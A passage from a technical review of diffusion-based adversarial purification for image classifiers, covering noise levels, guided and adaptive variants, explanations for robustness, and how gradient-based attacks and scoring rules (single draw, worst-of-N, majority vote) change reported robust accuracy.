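The right noise level also depends on the task. On photographs of faces with a budget of 16/255, raising the noise level from 0.4 to 0.5 barely changed an eyeglasses classifier's accuracy on clean images, which went from 93.87% to 93.77%. A smile classifier's clean accuracy fell from 89.78% to 87.62%, presumably because a smile involves finer detail. Robust accuracy rose in both cases.

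*DiffAttack* (2023) reports the same rise and fall in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its own attack. It also gives a second reason to avoid very low noise levels, which is that they shorten purification and so make gradients easier for the attacker to compute. Some of the benefit of a higher $t^*$ may therefore come from making the attack harder to compute rather than from cleaning the image better.

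### The original results

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with the best adversarially trained models that used no extra data. These are their results under AutoAttack, on 512 test images per dataset:

| Data, budget and classifier | Clean accuracy with DiffPure | Robust accuracy with DiffPure | Best adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 65.24% |
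| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5, WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03% | 78.58% | 78.32% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255, ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255, DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% | 35.50% |

DiffPure had a larger advantage against attacks that the other defence was not trained against. A network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept 49.0% accuracy under that kind of attack, but only 19.2% under an $\ell_2$ attack and 4.8% under one that bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values. DiffPure, which was not trained on any of the three, kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% respectively.

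AutoAttack needs a gradient through the whole purifier, but storing every intermediate step takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which keeps memory use constant by solving a second equation backwards to reconstruct the steps approximately. Later attacks with better gradients reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64% to around 46%, so the table reflects what people believed in 2022. AutoAttack with these approximate gradients was still the most demanding test that any purifier had passed at the time. Under BPDA and EOT, the usual attack on earlier purifiers, DiffPure's robust accuracy would have been 81.40%.

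Purification took 10.56 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a V100 graphics processor at $t^* = 0.1$, compared with 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone. An ImageNet image took 17.14 seconds at $t^* = 0.15$. Nie and colleagues conceded that these times rule out real-time use.

### Guiding the purifier with the input

One way to use more noise without losing the picture is to keep pulling the image back towards the input. After each denoising step, a guided purifier computes the distance $d$ between its current estimate and the incoming image $x'$, and reduces it a little:

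$$\hat{x}_0 \leftarrow \hat{x}_0 - R\, \nabla_{\hat{x}_0}\, d(\hat{x}_0, x') .$$

The constant $R$ sets the strength of the pull. GDMP, an early guided method, measures the distance by squared error or a structural similarity score. MimicDiffusion uses the Manhattan distance (the sum of absolute differences) and tries to follow the path the reverse process would have taken from a clean image.

The weakness is that $x'$ may be the adversarial image. This is clearest in MimicDiffusion, because it can start from the highest noise level. At $t^* = 1$ the standard schedule leaves the input with under 1% of its contrast, and the attacker's pattern shifts the noisy image by only about 0.02 standard deviations. The noise hides the attack, but it also hides the picture, so almost everything in the purified image comes from the guidance, which can bring the attacker's pattern back. *NADD* (Nguyen,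 Ta and colleagues, 2026) attributes GDMP's poor results under attacks with full gradients to this effect.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested GDMP with and without its guidance, using PGD with EOT at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Guidance by squared error raised clean accuracy from 91.41% to 91.80% and robust accuracy from 40.82% to 40.97%. Guidance by structural similarity reduced robust accuracy to 38.18%. The guidance preserved slightly more of the picture but did not usefully improve robustness.

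### Putting the noise in particular places

DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every part of every image. Several later methods vary the amount, on the grounds that an attack does not affect all parts equally.

Divide-and-Conquer varies the noise by region. It adds strong noise to the regions that most influence the classifier, because changes there help an attacker most, and weaker noise elsewhere. SSNI (sample-specific noise injection) varies the noise by image. It estimates how far an image is from natural images using the length of the score vector, which tends to be greater for unnatural images, and sets $t^*$ accordingly. MANI-Pure varies the noise by frequency, adding more at the high frequencies where natural images have little content and adversarial changes stand out.

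All three rules depend on the input, so an attacker who knows the rule can try to exploit it. Against SSNI, for example, they could look for an adversarial image with a short score vector, which would receive little noise. Against MANI-Pure, they could use broad, smooth changes in the frequencies that the method protects.

The evidence that targeted noise helps is weak, even when the attacker doesn't know the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) compared these designs with simpler ones in a grey-box test on images for AI agents. Divide-and-Conquer's region mask raised robust accuracy from 84.2% to 87.5%, a difference that could be due to chance at this sample size. The mask did avoid the drop of 8.5 percentage points in clean accuracy that strong noise everywhere caused. SSNI had lower robust accuracy than a single fixed noise level (56.7% against 75.0%) and the same clean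 accuracy (90.5%).

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested the methods on ImageNet images with perturbations of up to 4/255. PGD attacks that ignored the purifier succeeded 6.0% of the time against both DiffPure and Divide-and-Conquer and 6.2% against SSNI. They then attacked a simple three-step DDIM purifier and reused the resulting images against the three methods. These images fooled the classifier 63.6% of the time behind DiffPure, which applies noise uniformly, 69.6% behind Divide-and-Conquer and 91.2% behind SSNI.

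### More noise and fewer steps

NADD adds more noise everywhere and limits the damage in another way. It uses EDM, a newer family of diffusion models that needs far fewer steps. During the reverse process, it pulls the image towards a target near the input but not at it:

$$\bar{x} = x' + r\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}, \qquad \kappa_{\min} \le r \le \kappa_{\max} ,$$

where $v$ is a random direction. The possible targets form a ring around the input. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the inner edge prevents the purifier from rebuilding the attack, as GDMP can, while the outer edge prevents it from losing the picture. The pull weakens as the noise decreases and stops entirely before the end. NADD also injects fresh noise along the way.

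The ring is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. An ImageNet image in this test has 196,608 pixel values, and a random direction in that many dimensions is almost exactly perpendicular to the attacker's pattern. The target $\bar{x}$ therefore contains nearly all of that pattern, plus some random noise. The proof also gives only a weak guarantee that the image clears the inner edge, with a probability of at least about 0.5% for 38 steps. If NADD removes the attack, the heavy noise and the final stretch without any pull are probably the main reasons.

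Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, 2.07 percentage points above the previous best. However, AutoAttack tends to overstate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies that found this, including one showing that PGD with EOT is more effective.

NADD's speed advantage is less doubtful. On an H100 graphics processor, it took 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 46.98 seconds for a defence by Lee and Kim that purifies each image eight times. Its shorter process also lets an evaluator compute exact gradients. By contrast, Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics processors to run a strong attack on 1,024 ImageNet images behind a conventional purifier.

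Simply skipping steps in an ordinary purifier is cheaper still, up to a point. Liu and colleagues did this with a DDPM purifier on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD, averaging ten gradients at each step:

| Network runs per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.51% | 21.78% |
| 10 | 73.34% | 36.72% |
| 20 | 81.45% | 45.21% |
| 50 | 85.54% | 46.78% |
| 100 | 85.94% | 47.27% |

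Using twenty runs takes a fifth of the compute and lowers robust accuracy by about two points, but clean accuracy falls by more than four points. With five runs, the purifier ruins about half of the clean images.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, redesigned the sampler for short runs. At each step, their method, DiffAP, estimates the clean image and then adds noise to the estimate again to reach the next level. Part of that noise can be the network's own prediction, as in DDIM, and part can be new:

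$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\left(\sqrt{1-k}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sqrt{k}\; z\right) .$$

With $k = 0$ this is DDIM, and with $k = 1$ all the noise is new. In tests on CIFAR-10 with five denoising steps, robust accuracy under PGD with EOT rose steadily with $k$. The final method uses $k = 1$ and adds guidance at every second step. Zhang and colleagues report robust accuracy more than 20 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods, with sampling ten times faster.

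In the limiting case, the purifier runs the network once and uses the estimate $\hat{x}_0$ directly. This takes little more compute than classification but blurs the image. It is also useful for proving guarantees, because the system just adds Gaussian noise once and then applies a fixed function.

### Training the purifier against attacks

None of these methods changes what the network has learned. Ordinary training uses only Gaussian noise, so the network is never trained to remove adversarial patterns. Liu and colleagues address this by adversarially training the purifier instead of the classifier. They search for a perturbation that makes a classifier mislabel the one-step estimate $\hat{x}_0$. They then replace the perturbation's values with Gaussian numbers in the same rank order, so that the largest value becomes the largest Gaussian number. This keeps the pattern but makes it statistically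 similar to the noise used in ordinary training. They mix the result with ordinary noise and train the network to remove both.

On CIFAR-10, this raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 55.96% to 62.11% under the same attack as in the table above, and its clean accuracy from 89.26% to 89.94%. It also helped classifiers not used in the training. For example, robust accuracy rose from 48.93% to 52.54% for a larger WideResNet with a DDPM purifier. On ImageNet, the gain was only about one percentage point.

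*LoRID* (2024) leaves the network unchanged and repeats the early, low-noise part of the diffusion process several times, instead of running it once to a high noise level. The paper derives a smaller purification error for this approach with the same total number of steps.

### Do purified images move back towards the original?

Researchers disagree about why purification works. The oldest explanation, which is also the idea behind Defense-GAN, is that purification projects the image back onto the surface of natural images. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) still describes DiffPure this way. If the explanation also means that purification undoes the attacker's change, the purified image should be closer to the clean original than the adversarial image was.

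Liu and Wei (2025), in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, found that purification moved adversarial images farther from the clean originals rather than closer. In one CIFAR-10 test, the $\ell_2$ distance from the clean image grew from 1.149 before purification to 3.078 after it. The distance also grew with other attacks, with other samplers, on ImageNet, and even when they skipped the initial noise. By a standard measure of visual similarity, the purified images also looked less like the originals than the adversarial ones did.

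This result is still compatible with a looser version of the projection theory, in which a purified image could be a different but equally natural picture of the same cat. In some tests, the distribution of purified images did move closer to that of clean images, as the theorem about KL divergence would suggest. But this closeness did not predict robustness. DDIM brought the two distributions closest together and was the least robust of the three samplers compared.

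### Randomness

The second explanation is that purifiers defeat attacks mainly by being unpredictable. Nie and colleagues had already found a strong hint of this when they removed the fresh noise from DiffPure's reverse process. Robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose slightly.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea directly by telling the attacker which random numbers the purifier would draw. These are the results for a DDPM purifier on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

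| Random numbers the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Those for the initial noise | 45.41% |
| Those for the reverse process | 35.25% |
| All of them | 16.80% |

Knowing the initial noise in advance helped an attacker little against this purifier, as expected if the noise works by washing out the attack. But the same knowledge left a DDIM purifier, which has no other randomness, with almost no robustness. Both purifiers stayed robust as long as some of their randomness was unknown to the attacker.

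This is because each draw is vulnerable to different perturbations. Liu and Wei calculated attacks for different fixed draws, and the resulting perturbations had an average correlation of only 0.08. When they tested an attack for one draw on another, accuracy was 77.4%. EOT looks for a direction that works on average, and the result had a correlation of 0.17 with the best attack on the draw that the purifier then used. Even when Liu and colleagues averaged the attack over 128 known draws, it did much less damage than an attack on a single known draw. So for this purifier, no amount of averaging would recover the full strength of an attack on one known draw.

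But more randomness can also lower robust accuracy. *Purify++* (2023) tested fresh noise at strengths from zero to the standard amount, and reports the highest robust accuracy, 93.36%, at three quarters of that amount. Nie and colleagues found that varying $t^*$ at random by up to 0.015 raised average robust accuracy to 72.14%, while varying it by up to 0.025 lowered it to 69.21%. The steady rise that Zhang and colleagues found with DiffAP may therefore be limited to very short runs with guidance.

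An attacker normally can't know the random numbers, so 16.80% is not the robust accuracy of a deployed system. But the adversarial image still succeeds for some draws of those numbers, and an attacker who can submit it repeatedly gets a new draw each time.

### Contraction

Some robustness remains even when the attacker knows every random number. Liu and Wei measured it at 23.7% on CIFAR-10, somewhat above the figure from Liu and colleagues, whereas an undefended classifier scores about zero. They attribute this to purification pulling nearby images closer together when the random numbers are fixed. When they purified many slightly different versions of one image with the same random numbers, the average distance from the centre of the group fell from 1.004 to 0.241. With different random numbers for each version, it rose to 3.282. Purification thus shrinks the whole neighbourhood of an image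 and moves it to a new place that depends mostly on the random numbers.

They measured the shrinkage with a compression rate, the distance between two purified images divided by the distance between the originals. A rate of 0.25 means that the purifier reduces a change to a quarter of its size. This should act like a smaller budget for the attacker, and the rate did track robustness. The table gives results for DDPM with the random numbers fixed, where step 100 corresponds to $t^* = 0.1$:

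| Noise level (steps out of 1,000) | Compression rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 200 | 0.187 | 39.5% |
| 300 | 0.185 | 40.2% |

A purifier that skipped the initial noise and ran only the reverse process compressed more strongly at step 100, with a rate of 0.195, and had 34.9% robust accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the initial noise removes the attack. DDIM compressed less, with a rate of 0.281, and had 10.9% robust accuracy. The robustness figures are less certain at the highest levels, because Liu and Wei suspect that long processes also degrade the attacker's gradients.

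The compression rates in the table are for random changes to the image. At step 100, the purifier shrank these to less than a quarter of their size. The rate for perturbations found by PGD was 0.989 on images where the attack succeeded and 0.798 where it failed, so successful attacks passed through almost intact. Liu and Wei's analysis of the purifier's derivatives suggests why. Over 90% of directions in pixel space shrink to less than a quarter, but 1.3%, or about 40 of the 3,072, don't shrink at all, and an attacker with the right gradient can find them. A perfect projection onto a GAN's range has the same weakness.

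Wang and colleagues reach a related conclusion with a different experiment. They added five random patterns to an image, purified each version ten times and compared the average outputs with the purified original. Few locations returned to their original value. Many shifted in the same direction whether the pattern had raised or lowered the input, which they interpret as smoothing rather than reversal. However, all five comparisons use the same average for the purified original, so a chance error in it would also look like a consistent shift. Liu and Wei's experiments are stronger evidence because they fix the random numbers.

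Contraction and randomness can both contribute to robustness, and the known-draw experiment gives a rough estimate of how much each contributes. The DDPM purifier had 47 points of robust accuracy under an ordinary white-box attack and lost about 30 of them once the attacker knew the draw. The adversarial training of Liu and colleagues increased the part that remained, so the two sources of robustness can improve separately. *PurSAMERE* uses no randomness and always moves an image to a nearby peak of a smoothed version of the probability. It reports higher accuracy than other purifiers when the attacker knows the whole process.

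## How robust diffusion purification is when the attacker knows about it

The original tests of DiffPure gave the attacker full knowledge of the purifier, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 70.64% against perturbations of up to 8/255. Two features of those tests inflated the figure. The attack used a poor approximation of the gradient, and Nie and colleagues purified each finished adversarial image only once, so the defence was credited with a success if that one random purification led to a correct classification. Better gradients alone reduce the figure to about 46%. How much further it falls depends on how one scores a defence that can give a different answer each time.

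### Why the gradient takes so much memory

At $t^* = 0.1$, DiffPure runs its diffusion network 100 times. Write one of these steps as $x_{i-1} = F_i(x_i, z_i)$, where $z_i$ is the fresh noise, and let $v_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $x_i$. The chain rule gives

$$v_i = J_i^\top v_{i-1} ,$$

where $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F_i$ at $x_i$. The attacker computes $v_0$ from the classifier and works back to the input one step at a time.

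Each $J_i$ depends on the values the network computed internally while processing $x_i$. Standard software keeps these values in memory until the backward pass reaches them, so 100 steps need about 100 times as much memory as one. In *DiffAttack*'s tests, which used batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images on a workstation graphics processor, this approach ran out of memory before reaching 30 steps.

BPDA avoids backpropagating through the purifier by treating it as the identity function on the backward pass, but it hardly works against diffusion purification. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured 81.45% robust accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA. Wang and colleagues explain why by comparing purifiers on clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression return almost the same image, so the identity is a fair approximation, whereas diffusion purifiers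 make structured changes even when there is no perturbation to remove. Some researchers still use BPDA because it takes less computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), for example, cites the computational demands of the full gradient.

### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues wanted a gradient through the whole process without storing it. The adjoint method treats purification as a continuous process in which the image changes at a rate $f(x,t)$, plus noise. The gradient $a(t)$ of the loss with respect to $x(t)$ then obeys an equation of its own:

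$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} a .$$

The noise drops out because it doesn't depend on the image. A numerical solver starts from the purified image and runs both equations back towards the input, reconstructing $x(t)$ as it goes. Memory use therefore stays constant however long the process is.

This would give the true gradient if the steps were infinitely small. Because the steps are finite, the reconstructed states drift away from the ones the purifier passed through, and the solver evaluates the derivatives at the wrong points. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure's robust accuracy against PGD with EOT was 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used a better approximation of the gradient.

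They also tested SODEF, a different kind of defence whose developers had relied on the adjoint method. With adjoint gradients, its robust accuracy was 57.76%, which looked better than the underlying classifier's 53.69%. With ordinary backpropagation it was 49.28%, so the defence had made the classifier slightly less robust.

### Shorter processes and extra losses

Lee and Kim's surrogate process was the better approximation. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones, so the attacker computes gradients through a shortened purifier that fits in memory, with perhaps 10 steps instead of 100. The resulting image then goes through the full purifier for the test.

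This is still an approximation, but the gradient is correct for a very similar purifier. Attacking with this gradient reduced the robust accuracy of GDMP, the guided purifier, from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. With the surrogate process, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy, nearly 17 percentage points more than PGD with EOT did, so Lee and Kim advise against relying on AutoAttack for these defences.

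*DiffAttack* addresses a different worry, which is that the gradient vanishes or explodes over thousands of network layers. It adds a loss at intermediate steps, where the path back to the input is shorter:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\alpha(t)\, d(x_t, x'_t)\right] .$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at noise level $t$ during noising, $x'_t$ is the partly purified image at the same level during denoising, and $d$ is a distance between them. $\alpha(t)$ weights each step, and $\lambda$ weights the whole term. Maximising this loss makes the purifier reconstruct the image badly. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 46.88%.

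However, a bad reconstruction does not reliably produce a wrong label. Ordinary purification already moves images away from the clean originals, and the classifier usually still labels them correctly. Later tests with exact gradients suggest that the extra loss contributes little. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) reimplemented the attack and compared it with plain AutoAttack using the same gradients. By majority vote over ten purified copies, both attacks left DiffPure with 39.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet with the DeiT-S classifier, the version with extra losses was weaker, leaving 42.21% accuracy compared with 32.81% for plain AutoAttack.

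### Storing states and recomputing steps

Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient at a modest cost in time. It relies on the fact that an image is tiny compared with the values inside a network that processes it. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Run the purifier forwards and save only the image and the noise at each step.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified image.
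3. Go to the last step, rerun it from its saved image and noise, and keep the network's internal values this time.
4. Use them to pass the gradient back through that one step, then delete them.
5. Repeat for the step before, until the gradient reaches the input.

For a CIFAR-10 image, 100 saved states of 3,072 numbers take about 1.2 megabytes, and the noise takes the same amount. Only one step's internal values are in memory at a time, but every step has to be run twice.

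Du, Hill and Cai built their *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* on this method. They report that it roughly doubled the time per attack step while keeping memory constant. The complete attack on DiffPure took 18 minutes per image, compared with 23 for the adjoint attack it replaces and about 4 for the surrogate. When they re-ran the adjoint attack on a small sample of images, averaging over 50 draws, accuracy fell only from 93.33% to 91.67%.

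*ADBM* (2024) also used checkpointing to re-evaluate DiffPure. These are the published results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with one draw per finished image:

| Evaluation of DiffPure | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 46.84% |
| *DiffAttack* | Adjoint, with extra losses | 46.88% |
| *ADBM* | Checkpointed | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Checkpointed | 48.05% |
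| Du and colleagues | Checkpointed | 45.69% |

Five evaluations with different code gave results within about two and a half points of each other. Du and colleagues used 510 images, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points, and Kassis and colleagues used 256, which gives 3.1. The differences among the later figures could therefore be sampling error, but the difference between them and the first figure is far too large to be due to chance.

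### Errors in the gradient code

Checkpointing is exact only if the recomputed step is identical to the original. Kassis and colleagues inspected earlier attacks and found several ways the two steps could differ.

One fault concerns the time that the diffusion network receives along with the image. The widely used solver library torchsde converts the time to its own number format, while code that recomputes the steps may keep it in another. The two formats round differently, and the discrepancy accumulates. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image, the error in the gradient exceeded 90% of the gradient's length once $t^*$ reached 0.03. At DiffPure's usual 0.1, the error was as long as the gradient. Kassis and colleagues infer that several earlier attacks probably had this fault, since they probably used the same library.

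The most serious error affects guided purifiers. When GDMP uses squared error to pull its estimate $\hat{x}_0$ towards the incoming image $x'$, a guidance step of strength $R$ is

$$\hat{x}_0 \leftarrow \hat{x}_0 - 2R(\hat{x}_0 - x') = (1 - 2R)\,\hat{x}_0 + 2R\,x' .$$

The guidance depends directly on the input, with derivative $2R$. But the purifier computes the guidance as a gradient, and standard software by default treats a gradient computed inside a program as a constant, so it computes a derivative of zero for this route from the input to the output. In the GDMP test, the resulting error vector was more than 10,000 times as long as the correct gradient.

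In MimicDiffusion, the input affects the result only through guidance, so an attacker who leaves guidance out of the gradient calculation gets no useful gradient. The original evaluation reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives, they measured 25.78% by majority vote over 128 draws, and 2.73% when a single failure among those draws counted as a break. MimicDiffusion was less robust than plain DiffPure, which it was supposed to improve on.

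Other errors made less difference. Attackers commonly average 10 or 20 gradients per step for EOT, but the noise in the average keeps falling until about 64 gradients are averaged. Graphics libraries can run slightly different calculations when they repeat a step, but this changed the gradient by less than one part in 10,000.

Against DiffPure, exact gradients are only a small improvement on Lee and Kim's surrogate. In the single-draw test, Kassis and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 48.05% with exact gradients, compared with Lee and Kim's published 46.84% with the surrogate. By majority vote over ten draws, robust accuracy was 39.45% with exact gradients and 43.75% with the surrogate, a difference of 11 images out of 256. Exact gradients strengthen the attack more against guided purifiers, with GDMP's robust accuracy falling from about 24% to 19.53% on a single draw.

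### When the exact gradient is useless

Du and colleagues, including Hill, also attacked the energy-based purifier of Hill, Mitchell and Zhu. The purifier's reported robust accuracy was 54.90% under BPDA with EOT. An attack using full gradients reduced robust accuracy to 6.08%, but on a modified version of the purifier.

The modification was necessary because each purification step already follows the gradient of the energy $U$. Differentiating a step therefore requires second derivatives:

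$$J = I - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(x) ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tau$ is the step size. The original energy network used an activation function made of two straight lines, which makes $U$ a patchwork of flat pieces. Its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so $J = I$ and the exact gradient is the same as BPDA's. The jumps between pieces, which do affect the result, never appear in it.

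Du and colleagues trained a second purifier with a smooth activation function. Its accuracy under BPDA was 49.80%, close to the original's 53.5% in their tests, so it was not obviously weaker. The full-gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 6.08%. An attacker could probably also break the original by using the smooth network only on the backward pass, but the 6.08% doesn't measure that attack.

### What the theorem in DiffBreak proves

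Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect these failures. *DiffBreak* argues that the diffusion network is itself a learned model with faults, which an attacker can exploit by differentiating through it. Its central theorem states that an adaptive attack in effect changes the network's parameters, so that the purifier produces adversarial images instead of natural ones. This contradicts defenders' earlier argument that a purifier's output must look natural because the diffusion model was trained on natural images.

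The parameters don't literally change. The theorem writes them as depending on the input, so a change to the input counts as a change to them. To see what the proof establishes, let $M_y(u)$ be the probability that the classifier gives the true label $y$ to an image $u$, and let $\hat{x}$ be the purified image for one draw. The attacker wants to raise the expected probability of a wrong label, $Q(x) = \mathbb{E}[1 - M_y(\hat{x})]$. If everything is smooth, one can move the derivative inside the average and apply the chain rule:

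$$\nabla Q(x) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_x M_y(\hat{x})\right] = -\mathbb{E}\left[J^\top \nabla_u M_y(u)\big|_{u=\hat{x}}\right] ,$$

where $J$ now covers the whole purification process. The average over $N$ draws approaches this value as $N$ grows, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. That is the standard justification for EOT, and it is correct.

The theorem doesn't show that the attack will succeed. It would apply equally to a smooth purifier that shrinks every small change around an image to a hundredth of its size and preserves the image's class. Against that purifier, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 would have an effective budget of 0.08/255. Experiments are needed to find out whether a real purifier has directions that let an attack through.

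The claim that the attack targets the diffusion network "rather than the classifier" is also doubtful. The proof includes a form of the gradient in which only the probabilities of different purification paths change and the classifier's gradient, $\nabla_u M_y$, doesn't appear. But this form is equal to the one that attackers compute, in which $\nabla_u M_y$ is part of every term, so the attack uses weaknesses in both networks. The theorem is therefore a good argument against the view that attackers can't reach the purifier, but the evidence that DiffPure is vulnerable comes from the experiments.

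### Scoring a defence that gives random answers

Suppose that a purifier's random numbers cause the classifier to mislabel a certain adversarial image with probability $p$. There are three common ways to score it. Single-draw scoring purifies the image once and records the result. Worst-of-$N$ scoring purifies it $N$ times and counts any failure as a break. Majority voting also purifies it $N$ times, but counts a break only if the most common label is wrong. The image survives worst-of-$N$ scoring with probability

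$$(1-p)^N .$$

For majority voting, take the simple case in which all the failures give the same wrong label. The vote then fails when more than half of the draws do, and the probability of that comes from the binomial distribution. With ten draws:

| Chance that one draw fails | One draw passes | At least one of ten fails | A majority of ten fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 18% | Almost never |
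| 20% | 80% | 89% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 40% | 99.99% | 63% |

The middle row could describe an excellent defence or a hopeless one. If the service allows an attacker to submit the same image repeatedly, they will need five attempts on average. If it takes a vote, they will almost always fail. (A five-all tie occurs another 2.6% of the time.)

Voting also lowers accuracy on the images in the last row. As the number of voters grows, an image becomes almost certain to pass if $p$ is below one half and almost certain to fail if $p$ is above it. This explains why averaging over 50 draws instead of using one had opposite effects in two of Du and colleagues' tests of DiffPure. Under PGD, it lowered robust accuracy from 43.53% to 41.76% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, but raised it from 70.00% to 77.65% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. The $\ell_2$ attack had produced many images that failed occasionally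 but few that failed most of the time.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued for worst-of-$N$ scoring in *DiffHammer*. They found that 46.3% of adversarial images fooled DiffPure on some random draws but not others. A single draw can't measure how often such an image succeeds. Testing with one draw overstated robustness against ten submissions by 17.9 percentage points.

They also prove that an unbiased estimate of survival over $M$ submissions needs at least $M$ draws. In the row for 20%, a single draw passes 80% of the time, so an evaluator who takes its result as the answer for ten submissions will report 80% survival on average, when the true figure is 11%.

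### Attacking only some of the draws

EOT has a weakness when draws differ a lot. Suppose half of the draws fail if the attacker brightens a patch of the image and the other half fail if the attacker darkens it. The two gradients cancel, so the average gives no direction, although either change alone would succeed half of the time. *DiffHammer* proves that attacking the average is less effective than attacking one group when the best perturbations for the two groups are far enough apart.

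The DiffHammer attack therefore looks for the largest group of draws that share a weakness. At each step, it estimates the probability that each draw belongs to that group, weights the draw's gradient accordingly, and updates the image. It combines the gradients at the purified images and passes the result back through a single representative draw, so it needs one backward pass instead of $N$.

At a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, this attack reduced DiffPure's worst-of-ten accuracy to 35.16%, compared with 41.02% under PGD with EOT. The attack came close to its best result after 26 steps, while PGD took 114. However, Kassis and colleagues found that the published code stored states from a purifier with small steps but computed derivatives as though the steps were larger. This mismatch produced errors about as large as the gradient.

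They repeated the comparison at 8/255 with corrected gradients:

| Attack | DiffPure, worst of ten | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, worst of ten | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| AutoAttack | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

Kassis and colleagues conclude that the specialised attacks have no advantage over AutoAttack, and they attribute the differences in worst-of-ten accuracy to chance. This is hard to accept for DiffHammer on DiffPure, where the gap of seven points is 18 images out of 256, or more than two standard errors. DiffHammer's design also gives a reason to expect the gap, because concentrating on some of the draws should help an attacker who needs one failure and hurt one who needs a majority. Against GDMP's majority vote, DiffHammer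 was indeed the much weaker attack.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

The BPDA row is a reason for caution about the worst-of-ten figures. BPDA barely reduces DiffPure's accuracy when a single draw determines the prediction, and majority-vote accuracy is still 72.27%, but worst-of-ten accuracy is only 32.81%.

The reason is probably the stopping rule. Kassis and colleagues purify the image ten times after each attack step, for up to 100 steps, and stop at the first success. An image therefore has to be classified correctly in as many as 1,000 draws. If purification alone causes an error in one draw out of 200, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 draws is over 99%.

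Such accidents are common. Wang, Fu and colleagues found that DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered images was 90.98% on an average draw but 76.56% when all ten draws had to be right. The 17.19% in the table therefore describes an attacker who can make up to a thousand slightly different submissions, which is more than "worst of ten" suggests but realistic for some services.

A stricter test purifies only the finished image. Liu and colleagues had proposed this test with 20 draws, and Kassis and colleagues ran it with their own gradients. For the classifier in the table, DiffPure's accuracy was 35.16%, twice the stepwise figure. Part of the difference arises because the attack ran for 20 steps instead of 100.

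The same rule can affect majority voting. An image with a 20% chance of failing on each draw fails a majority vote of ten draws only 0.6% of the time, but it has a 47% chance of failing at least one of 100 independent votes. With 128 draws per vote, such chance failures almost never happen. This may partly explain why DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy rose from 39.45% with ten draws to 47.72% with 128, although the attacker also had 128 gradients to average instead of ten.

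Purification time grows more slowly than the number of draws, because a graphics processor can purify copies in parallel. On an A100, Kassis and colleagues measured 5.29 seconds for one CIFAR-10 draw, 6.54 seconds for ten and 26.53 seconds for 128. The benefit is smaller on ImageNet, where one draw took about 7 seconds and eight took about 25.

Their ImageNet results at 4/255 show the same gap between the two scores. They used eight draws per image:

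| Purifier and classifier | Worst of eight | Majority of eight |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DiffPure, DeiT-S | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| GDMP, DeiT-S | 20.70% | 32.83% |

### Should one failed draw count as a break?

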